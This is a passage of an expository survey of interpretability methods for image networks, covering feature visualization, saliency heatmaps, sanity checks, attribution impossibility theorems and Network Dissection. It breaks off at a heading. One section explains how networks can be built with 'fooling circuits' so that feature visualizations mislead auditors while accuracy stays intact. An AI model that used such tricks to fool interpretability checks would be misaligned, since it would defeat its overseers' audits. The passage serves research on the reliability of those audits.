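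The two-pixel unit can show how badly this can go wrong. Let the first number measure how much boat hull a picture contains, compared with the average, and let the second measure how much water. The weights (2, −1) mean that hull raises the output and water lowers it. Suppose that hull and water usually occur together in the data, with a correlation of 0.8, and that the expert has learned this. If the expert is a bell curve with variances of 1, it adds −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x to the score, where Σ is the table of variances and correlations, and the best picture becomes

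x = Σw = (2 − 0.8, 1.6 − 1) = (1.2, 0.6)

The prototype now contains more water than average, although water lowers the unit's output. It fairly represents what a likely high-scoring photograph contains, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what raises the score. Building images was supposed to show what raises the score better than searching for them does.

Even with an accurate prior, the best image may be atypical. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that activation maximization returns the peak of a distribution, which in many dimensions can look nothing like an ordinary sample. For example, if the 12,288 numbers in a picture vary independently around grey, the most probable picture is plain grey, but virtually every picture drawn from the distribution looks like static and lies about 111 standard deviations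 from the grey one. Zhou and colleagues also show that any penalty R(x) acts as a hidden prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)), so a smoothness penalty makes an image smoother whether or not the unit responds to smooth things.

Researchers' choices are also a source of bias. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* argues that researchers have in effect tuned these procedures for intelligibility, because they keep a change only if it makes the images easier to understand. The images may still be faithful, but their readability is not evidence of this if people selected the method because it produces readable images.

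A single prototype can be too narrow for a unit in the middle of a network, as it can for a class. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then generated several images at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. The photographs that produced high outputs from the unit broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

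### Whether the images help people predict a unit's output

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from these images. They used GoogLeNet, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues had studied, and units from many of its layers. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that gave a unit a very high output and nine that gave it a very low one. Between them were two new photographs, and the participant had to pick the one with the high output. Sometimes the reference images were synthetic, made by the method of Olah and colleagues. Sometimes they were photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. (The equivalent for a language model is to collect the passages of text that give a unit its highest output.)

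In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, with no reference images. The synthetic images were therefore informative, but photographs, included only as a simple baseline, raised accuracy to 92%, and people gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

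Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural inputs. This seems right for most purposes, though synthetic images might still tell us more about how a network handles unusual inputs. The researchers also chose the test photographs from the two extremes of each unit's output to make the task as easy as possible, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure.

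In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a different test for the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. They took a photograph that produced a high output from a unit and made two copies, each with a patch of average colour, such as a grey-brown square, over a different part. Participants had to say which copy gave the higher output. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye, and not to the whole face, should be able to do this.

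The experiment used 323 crowd workers and gave these results:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The synthetic images had no significant advantage over the photographs. Even a rule that uses no information about the unit, and just picks the copy whose patch covers the less varied part of the photograph, was right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so a lack of effort by the workers probably doesn't explain the result. The fixed-size square patches may have been too crude to separate an eye from a face, but the study found no sign that synthetic images give the special causal insight people had attributed to them.

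Both studies used GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network. They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by drawing the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's output instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with photographs, so people learn little from either kind of reference image about a unit outside its extremes.

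Some of the accuracy in these studies may not reflect understanding. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the two-choice task, but instead of the photographs with the highest outputs they showed ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, where guessing would give 50%, apparently by using the low-output images to rule out the wrong answer. We therefore shouldn't read 82% as a measure of how well people understood the units. This strategy doesn't explain the advantage of photographs, however. When Borowski and colleagues showed only a single high-output image, with no low-output images to help rule out an answer, accuracy was still higher with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%).

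### A circuit that produces the wrong image

The human studies test whether people can learn something from the images, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examine whether the images necessarily contain any true information about the units. They call a visualization method unreliable if two units can have the same image but behave differently on the inputs that matter, and they built networks in which this happens.

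Their first construction involves six units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Unit E is a small added classifier that outputs 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is a synthetic image in the making. This is an easy distinction, because the search starts from noise and never looks much like a photograph on the way. Units B and C act as gates, and unit A adds their outputs together. With k as some very large number, and with every negative total set to zero, we can write the circuit as:

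B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

If k = 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1, then B = max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and C = 8, so A = 8. On photographs, A behaves as a feather unit. But if activation maximization on A starts from a patch of noise with D = 0.5, F = 0.3 and E = 0, then C = 0 and B = 0.5, so A equals D. The gradient of A is then the gradient of the doughnut unit, and the search moves towards an image of a doughnut.

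Geirhos and colleagues added a copy of the circuit to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet. They could then shuffle the synthetic images among the layer's units, or make the images show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The loss came from the added classifier, which was right 99.49% of the time.

Their second construction needs no classifier and instead relies on synthetic images usually activating a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. They added units with a bias so negative that no photograph in the data could activate them, but the extreme values reached during the search for a synthetic image could. In a different network, ResNet-50, this made the synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

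This does not show that ordinary networks contain such circuits. Geirhos and colleagues say the scenario may rarely be plausible, and they offer it mainly as a proof of concept. The scenario matters most for auditing, because reassuring feature visualizations prove very little if a company can alter its network before a regulator examines it.

### Different paths through an ordinary network

The fooling circuit works because it processes photographs and synthetic images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked whether something similar happens in an unmanipulated network. They used the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for a class, so its correct meaning is known.

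For every layer, they used a rank correlation to measure how similar the activations for a synthetic "cat" image were to those for photographs of cats. They scaled the results so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of two different classes. The value was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where a synthetic cat resembled real cats about as little as it resembled aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

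Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The low values in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, since units there are thought to respond to parts of objects. These results bear on the stricter of the two requirements from the previous section, that a mapping must describe the network's internal steps as well as predict its outputs.

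I would still put the conclusion a little less strongly. The correlation gives equal weight to every unit in a layer, including many that hardly affect the "cat" score. The few that do matter could behave alike for both kinds of image while the rest differ. The test also covered only one method and the units in the last layer of one network. A method that passed the test could still be unreliable. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to an X-ray that finds no fracture but can't rule out other illnesses.

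### What knowing the maximum can guarantee

The third part of the paper is a theorem about how well we can predict a unit's output for a new input in the best possible case, where the search has found the inputs that give the highest and lowest outputs, and we know both output values. Let f(x) be the unit's output, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for an input x of d numbers that also lie between 0 and 1.

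If we always guess halfway between the lowest and highest values, we will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that the images can't guarantee a smaller error. For any method of turning them into predictions, and any unit f, there is a function f′ of the same general kind, with exactly the same two images and values, for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This holds for arbitrary functions, for neural networks, and for neural networks trained to fit data. A second theorem shows that the images can't even guarantee that we can tell whether a new input's output is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

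Two units can have the same synthetic images but respond differently to other inputs. For example, with inputs between 0 and 1, one unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both have their lowest output, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest, 1, at (1, 1), so their images are the same. But for the input (1, 0), the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1. The images are guaranteed to let us predict a unit's output for every input only if its function is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. If we know that the function changes very slowly, we can tell whether the output for a new input is closer to the lowest or the highest value.

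The theorem shows that units with misleading images exist, but not that they are common in trained networks. It also assumes a simpler method than the ones people use. With the squared-norm penalty and λ = 0.5, the two units above would have different prototypes, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which reveal their weights exactly. A penalty can therefore add information as well as distort it. But recovering the weights this way depends on the units being linear, which we generally can't assume about a unit in a deep network.

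Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualizations useful for analysing what a network represents, but recommend them only for exploring ideas, not for confirming them. They also advise people to look at photographs alongside the synthetic images, while noting that others have since found ways to manipulate the choice of photographs too. They see two options for future methods: giving up activation maximization, or building networks with a structure simple enough to support guarantees.

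### Replies and newer methods

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes the poor results in the human studies to unrealistic images and to using feature visualizations in isolation, and recommends using feature visualizations to supplement other methods. It also argues against judging them by realism, because an informative image may have to look unnatural if the network relies on something spurious. This is reasonable, but it makes strange images harder to check, since we can't tell by looking whether the strangeness comes from the network or from a search that went wrong.

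Most recent work has tried to make the images more realistic. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs, instead of maximizing the output. The paper mainly compares this method with MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at a level typical of photographs and searches only over how the frequencies line up. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29% of MACO's. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the images also came much closer to the right class with VITAL.

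These are large improvements in readability, but it is less clear whether they improve faithfulness. Görgün and colleagues criticise generators because nobody can tell which parts of an image come from the generator, but their method has a similar weakness. To visualise a class, they use randomly selected photographs from that class as references. If photographs of lifeboats contain water, matching their activations will tend to put water in the image, even if the "lifeboat" score doesn't depend on it. For units in the middle of the network, they reduce this problem by weighting each activation by how much it contributed to the unit's output.

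Zhou and colleagues propose to draw samples instead of looking for a peak. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images, as a diffusion model (a type of image generator) has learned it, and let s(x) be the output for a feature. They sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where β sets how strongly the feature counts. Among all distributions with the same average output, this one stays closest to natural images. They tried it on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision network, and asked four people and two AI models to rate sets of images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they shared a meaning. The human average was 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO.

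Sampling solves the problem of untypical peaks but not the problem of the water. For the two-pixel unit with β = 1, the samples scatter around (1.2, 0.6), the same point as the prototype. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior of natural images may favour natural-looking results and miss unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses. Their raters judged how clear the images were, but nobody tested whether the raters' descriptions predicted a feature's output on new photographs.

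Colin and colleagues tested how well people could predict a feature's activity, using a task they couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. Other participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence. Across six networks, the location scores ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. DINOv2 had the lowest score, even though people described its features with the most confidence. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to how well people understood the features, but we can't attribute this to the synthetic images in particular because participants saw all three kinds of evidence together.

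## Heatmaps that show which pixels counted towards a decision

A heatmap starts from a photograph that the network has classified, so it avoids a problem with synthetic images, which can mislead because a network may process them differently from photographs. It is the standard example of an explanation in the 2017 sense, a set of input features that contributed to one decision. Many papers call it a saliency map or an attribution map.

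To make a heatmap, a method gives every pixel a number, called a relevance score, and a program colours the pixel to match. But a pixel can contribute to a decision in several senses, and different methods measure different ones.

### Three ways to score a feature

Suppose a unit computes f = max(0, 2a + 3b), where a measures how much boat hull a photograph shows and b measures how much orange paint. In a photograph of an unpainted lifeboat, a = 4 and b = 0, so the output is 8.

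Sensitivity analysis scores each feature by the square of its gradient:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The gradient is (2, 3), so hull scores 4 and paint scores 9. Paint scores higher although the photograph contains none, because the method measures how much the output would respond to a small change in each feature. Montavon and colleagues say that, for a network that detects cars, the method answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" and not what makes it a car. The scores add up to 13, the squared length of the gradient, so they don't divide up the output of 8.

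To divide up the output itself, we can use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slopes at a nearby point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The slopes are those at x̃. If we choose x̃ so that f(x̃) = 0, the first term disappears and each remaining term belongs to one feature. For most functions this leaves an error. But if a network has no biases and its units only set negative totals to zero, multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The slopes then stay the same all the way from x down to zero, so we can take x̃ as close to zero as we like, and the error vanishes:

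f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This method is called gradient times input. Hull scores 4 × 2 = 8 and paint scores 0 × 3 = 0, and the two scores add up to the output of 8. These scores show which features in the photograph produced the output. A feature scores highly only if it is present and the network responds to it.

"Present" here means different from zero, and zero isn't always the right comparison. If lifeboats usually have b = 1, we might instead compare the photograph with a = 0, b = 1, where the output is 3. The difference of 5 is then 8 from the hull and −3 from the missing paint. Both splits are correct for their own baselines.

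Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit k divides its relevance Rₖ among the units j that feed into it, under a conservation rule:

Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ

No relevance appears or disappears on the way, so the pixel scores add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which divides at each junction but keeps the same total. A simple version divides relevance in proportion to positive contributions:

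Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ · aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺

Here aⱼ is the output of unit j, and wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight from unit j to unit k if that weight is positive, and zero otherwise. In the lifeboat example, the hull supplies all of the positive total, so the scores are again 8 and 0.

The methods give different results when a weight is negative. For example, max(0, 2a − b) equals 6 when a = 4 and b = 2. Gradient times input assigns 8 to a and −2 to b. The rule above assigns 6 and 0 because it ignores negative contributions. Another common rule, which doubles the positive relevance and then subtracts relevance for the negative contributions, assigns 12 and −6. Each pair adds up to 6, so conservation can't be used to determine which is right. Montavon and colleagues suggest choosing a rule by pixel-flipping, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the output falls. A faster fall means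 a better heatmap.

They also prefer relevance propagation because its scores change smoothly. For example, suppose a network outputs the larger of two inputs. If the inputs are 5 and 4.9, gradient times input gives scores of 5 and 0. If the inputs change slightly to 4.9 and 5, the scores jump to 0 and 5. Relevance propagation, applied to the small network that Montavon and colleagues use for this function, gives 2.55 and 2.45 in the first case and 2.45 and 2.55 in the second.

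### Random weights and shuffled labels

This arithmetic doesn't show that a heatmap reflects what a network learned in training. For a long time, researchers mostly judged heatmaps by eye, so a map that marked the bird in a photograph seemed good. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple check. If a heatmap shows something the network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed.

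In their first test, they compared a method's heatmap for a trained network with its heatmap for a network of the same design with random weights. This kind of random baseline works for any method of interpretation. They also randomized the trained weights gradually, from the output down, and then randomized each layer on its own. The main network was Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, whose weights they randomized in 17 steps. They also used two small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

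In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained the small networks until their answers matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If its heatmap looks the same as that of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmap can't be showing anything about how pictures relate to their correct labels.

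These were the main results:

| Method | How it scores pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How strongly the class score responds to each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Adds up the maps in the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each unit on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
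| Gradient times input | As above | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline picture to the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Mixed |

Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same heatmap no matter how many of a network's layers had random weights. In one case, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray and to a copy with completely random weights, and the two heatmaps were virtually indistinguishable.

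Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their heatmaps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The signs of the scores show whether a pixel counted for or against the class. These lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, a change that someone looking only at the strength of the colours would have missed.

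Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector on the same photographs. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. Its pictures closely resembled some of the heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation.

### How a heatmap can look right without any learning

A heatmap can get its recognisable shapes from the input image itself, most simply through multiplication. If we multiply each pixel of a handwritten digit by a random number, the black background stays at zero and the digit still stands out. Gradient times input gives much the same result when the gradient is random.

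Edges can appear in a heatmap even if the gradient isn't multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues explain this for a network with a single layer, which slides a three-by-three grid of weights over a picture, sets negative sums to zero and adds up the rest. Each pixel contributes to nine sums, and its gradient is the total of the weights that multiply it in the positive ones. In a plain patch of sky, all nine sums are equal, so either all or none are positive, and neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At the edge of a boat, some sums are positive and others aren't, so the gradient changes. This happens with random weights too. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar applies to deeper networks.

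Viewers interpret a heatmap using their own assumptions. Someone who sees red along the outline of a lifeboat already believes that a good classifier should use the outline, so the map seems to confirm that the network does. The same explanation might apply to Rudin's nearly identical heatmaps for two different classes.

### Is the random-weight test sound?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures distorted the results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct heatmap for a trained network marks the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so similar heatmaps for the two networks could both be correct.

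They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different pixels from a random one. In one task, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes, here the espresso. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network, but marked both objects for the random one. Guided Backpropagation also passed simpler tests with altered digits.

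This shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but it doesn't justify using the method on ordinary photographs. If a random network would have produced the same map, the map isn't evidence about training, even if it happens to be correct. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that is independent of the network, but they also worry that the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

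Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a second objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to develop relevance propagation, which does badly on the random-weight test, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their arguments are still good.

The first is that noise gets an excellent score. A method scores well if its maps before and after randomization are dissimilar, and two maps of unrelated random dots are about as dissimilar as possible. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which could explain part of their success on the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) had already suggested that random weights make a network's function less smooth and so add noise to the gradients.

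The second argument is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, whatever their weights, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units has outputs at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and a unit above them receives random weights. A theorem in the paper shows that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should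 also have stayed similar.

They also compared the random-weights test with one in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did much better on the blurring test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The random-weights test had ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order.

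The argument about lower layers doesn't explain the bone X-ray results, because that network had random weights throughout. The blurring result is also weaker evidence for Guided Backpropagation than it looks, because a method could find influential pixels in ordinary photographs just by marking prominent objects and edges, which often carry the useful information. An edge detector would be a sensible comparison for that test too.

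Binder and colleagues accept that heatmaps should depend on the weights, but conclude that the test should show only whether randomization has an effect, not rank the methods that pass. This seems right. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes fixes to the test. One version averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. Another randomizes every weight and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, which avoids comparing two maps for similarity.

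### Why scores that add up can still mislead

Even a heatmap that depends on the weights may not measure what its user wants to know. In the first lifeboat example, gradient times input gave orange paint a score of zero, yet adding one unit of paint would raise the output by 3, so a user would be wrong to read the zero as meaning that paint makes no difference.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

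- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its average output for a baseline.
- It is linear if, whenever the network's function is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would have got from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that measures how much the output changes when a feature is added to various combinations of the others.

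A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Network A computes f(x) = x. Network B computes 2x up to x = 0.75 and 3 − 2x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 for both. But increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's, so we can't tell from the score which network we have.

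With enough freedom in the shape of the function, this trick always works. We can fix any behaviour we like near the input, then bend the function further away until the feature gets any score we like. It follows that for any two kinds of local behaviour, and any rule for telling them apart from the scores,

true-negative rate ≤ 1 − true-positive rate

where each rate is the one for the least favourable network. Guessing at random achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee anything better. The plain gradient does succeed here if the question is about a small enough change, since it is 1 for network A and −2 for network B.

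Because this result concerns the worst case and trained networks may behave better, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether someone could use each method to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

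The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, so their result may not hold for larger regions. People usually read a heatmap to learn about areas such as the hull or the water, which the experiments didn't test. The theorem does extend to groups of features, though, so heatmaps aren't guaranteed to do better on regions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it directly on the network. For example, to find out whether an X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark, one can change the watermark many times and watch the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten pixels with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output can't change too abruptly. This is slow, and the computation needed grows quickly with the number of pixels. Each question also needs its own experiment, so the method doesn't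 provide a general-purpose heatmap.

### Testing heatmaps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the random-weight test, generally in the limited role that Binder and colleagues gave it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass it and still be useless for a given task. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model's predictions for a hurricane, combines it with a test that deletes parts of the input.

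The choice of similarity measure remains a problem. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of heatmap was compared before and after full randomization, and the two maps had a similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern. By that measure, the heatmap fails badly. But only 10.9% of the top-scoring tenth of the image stayed in the top tenth, close to the 10% expected by chance. The similarity was high largely because both maps were smooth and had no negative values.

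Tests that remove pixels have a similar weakness. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heatmaps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed parts of each scan in order of relevance and averaged the network's confidence along the way, so a lower score means a better heatmap. When they replaced the parts with black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order 0.355. The black patches were unlike anything in the data and probably disrupted the network wherever they were. When they instead blocked the parts inside the network so that it could not use them, the best methods scored 0.336 and a random order 0.512. The ranking of the top two methods also depended on how the parts were removed. The network was right only 57% of the time, so better networks might give different rankings. In scans with a malignant lesion, most methods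 marked the lesion, yet their scores differed substantially.

A method that works on one network may also fail on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image networks with different designs, and ranked the methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rankings for different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The box test also overstated how well the methods located the object. On three of the networks, GradCAM's top pixel was in the box for practically every photograph, but only 51% to 60% of its total relevance lay on the object itself. No method measured this way exceeded 60%, though a random map would average 18%.

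These last figures measure whether a heatmap marks the object, not whether it is faithful. If a network recognises lifeboats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should mark the water and so score poorly. A method that always marks the lifeboat would score well but hide the network's reliance on the water.

Features that tend to occur together, as hulls and water do, cause a further problem. Two networks trained on the same photographs could be equally accurate, with one relying mostly on hulls and the other mostly on water. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that in such cases no ranking of features can at once be true of each network, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. Their result concerns the overall importance of features, not single decisions, and their evidence comes mostly from tabular data. In 68% of 77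 public datasets, retraining changed which features came out as more important. They suggest averaging over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where the order keeps changing. This gives a stable account of what the data support, but doesn't show which of the two features a particular network relies on.

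## Matching units to a list of named visual concepts

Someone looking at a synthetic image or a heatmap still has to decide what it shows. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this judgement with a calculation. Here the domain people understand is a list of more than a thousand words, such as "lamp", "leg" and "black". The method compares a unit in an image network with the words on the list and labels the unit with the word that fits best.

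They also used the match to define interpretability. A unit is interpretable to the extent that it matches a concept on the list, and a layer is more interpretable if its units match more concepts. Unlike most of the definitions discussed earlier, this one doesn't depend on who the reader is, and it gives a number that anyone can compute and compare across networks.

### The overlap score

The words come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing sets of labelled pictures. It covers 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture, but most others apply to particular pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

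The method runs every Broden picture through the network and finds the level that the unit's output map exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges each map to the size of the picture and keeps the regions above that level, which form the unit's mask. For each concept, it compares the mask with the labelled pixels by a score called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in at least one of them)

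Both totals cover the whole collection rather than a single picture. A unit counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose the collection has 200,000 pixels, so that a unit's mask covers 1,000 of them. The label "boat" applies to 3,000 pixels, of which 400 are in the mask, so "boat" scores 400/(1,000 + 3,000 − 400) = 0.11. The other 600 pixels of the mask lie on water. The label "water" applies to 20,000 pixels, so it scores 600/(1,000 + 20,000 − 600) = 0.03. The unit therefore counts as a boat detector, although most of its mask lies on water.

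The score favours concepts that cover a small area. In this example, a concept covering more than 25,000 pixels could never pass the cutoff, because even a mask entirely inside it would score less than 1,000/25,000 = 0.04. Bau and colleagues say that changing the cutoff changes how many detectors they find but not how networks rank.

"Network Dissection" scores a layer by counting the different concepts its units detect, so ten units that detect lamps add only one to the score. It found mostly colours and textures in the early layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and more objects and parts in the last convolutional layer.

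Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers to check the labels. Each worker saw 15 pictures with a unit's strongest regions highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of them. The comparison used only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the ones people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The researchers attribute the low figure for early layers to a shortage of suitable colour and texture words in Broden. A unit can therefore score poorly even when people can tell what it detects, because its concept isn't on the list.

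### Rotating the axes

Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as single units. If so, we would learn little about a unit from its match with "lamp", since almost any direction in activation space would match some concept.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all 256. With only two units, whose outputs are a and b, a 45-degree rotation gives (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. If the first unit detects boats and the second lamps, a boat that produced (10, 0) now produces (7.1, −7.1), and a lamp that produced (0, 10) now produces (7.1, 7.1). The first new unit responds equally to boats and lamps, so its overlap with either one falls. The second still responds positively only to lamps, but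 with 256 units every new unit blends many old ones.

The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. If f(x) is the layer's activation vector, Q is the rotation and g is the rest of the network, then

g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The rotated network therefore gave exactly the same answers as the original, but its units matched 80% fewer concepts. The number of matched concepts fell steadily as the rotation grew.

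Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is separate from accuracy and that training settled on axes that line up with meaningful concepts. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), draws the same conclusions.

### Is the match a fact about the units?

Bau and colleagues used the same list of words before and after the rotation, so the list alone can't explain why the count fell, even if the count reflects the list more than the network. It is also plausible that single units are special, because AlexNet sets negative totals to zero in each unit separately.

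However, a random mixture of 256 units is a weak baseline, so beating it doesn't show that units are the best axes for understanding a layer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with principal components, the directions along which activation vectors vary most. The units were worse at reflecting what the network does and harder to understand. Switching to principal components is a rotation, so a well-chosen rotation may make a layer easier to understand, even though a random rotation makes it harder.

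The score also ignores everything below the top 0.5% of a unit's outputs. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a unit's highest outputs account for a very small part of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its lower outputs are often very different. A label can therefore fit the inputs that excite a unit most without fitting the inputs behind most of its causal effect. They suggest describing a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts instead.

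I think the rotation experiment supports the fairly modest claim that training made this layer's units match listed concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. The scores depend on how the network is arranged inside, since two networks that give the same output for every photograph got very different scores. The experiment doesn't show that the word "boat" adequately describes a boat detector.

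### The dispute over single units in 2026

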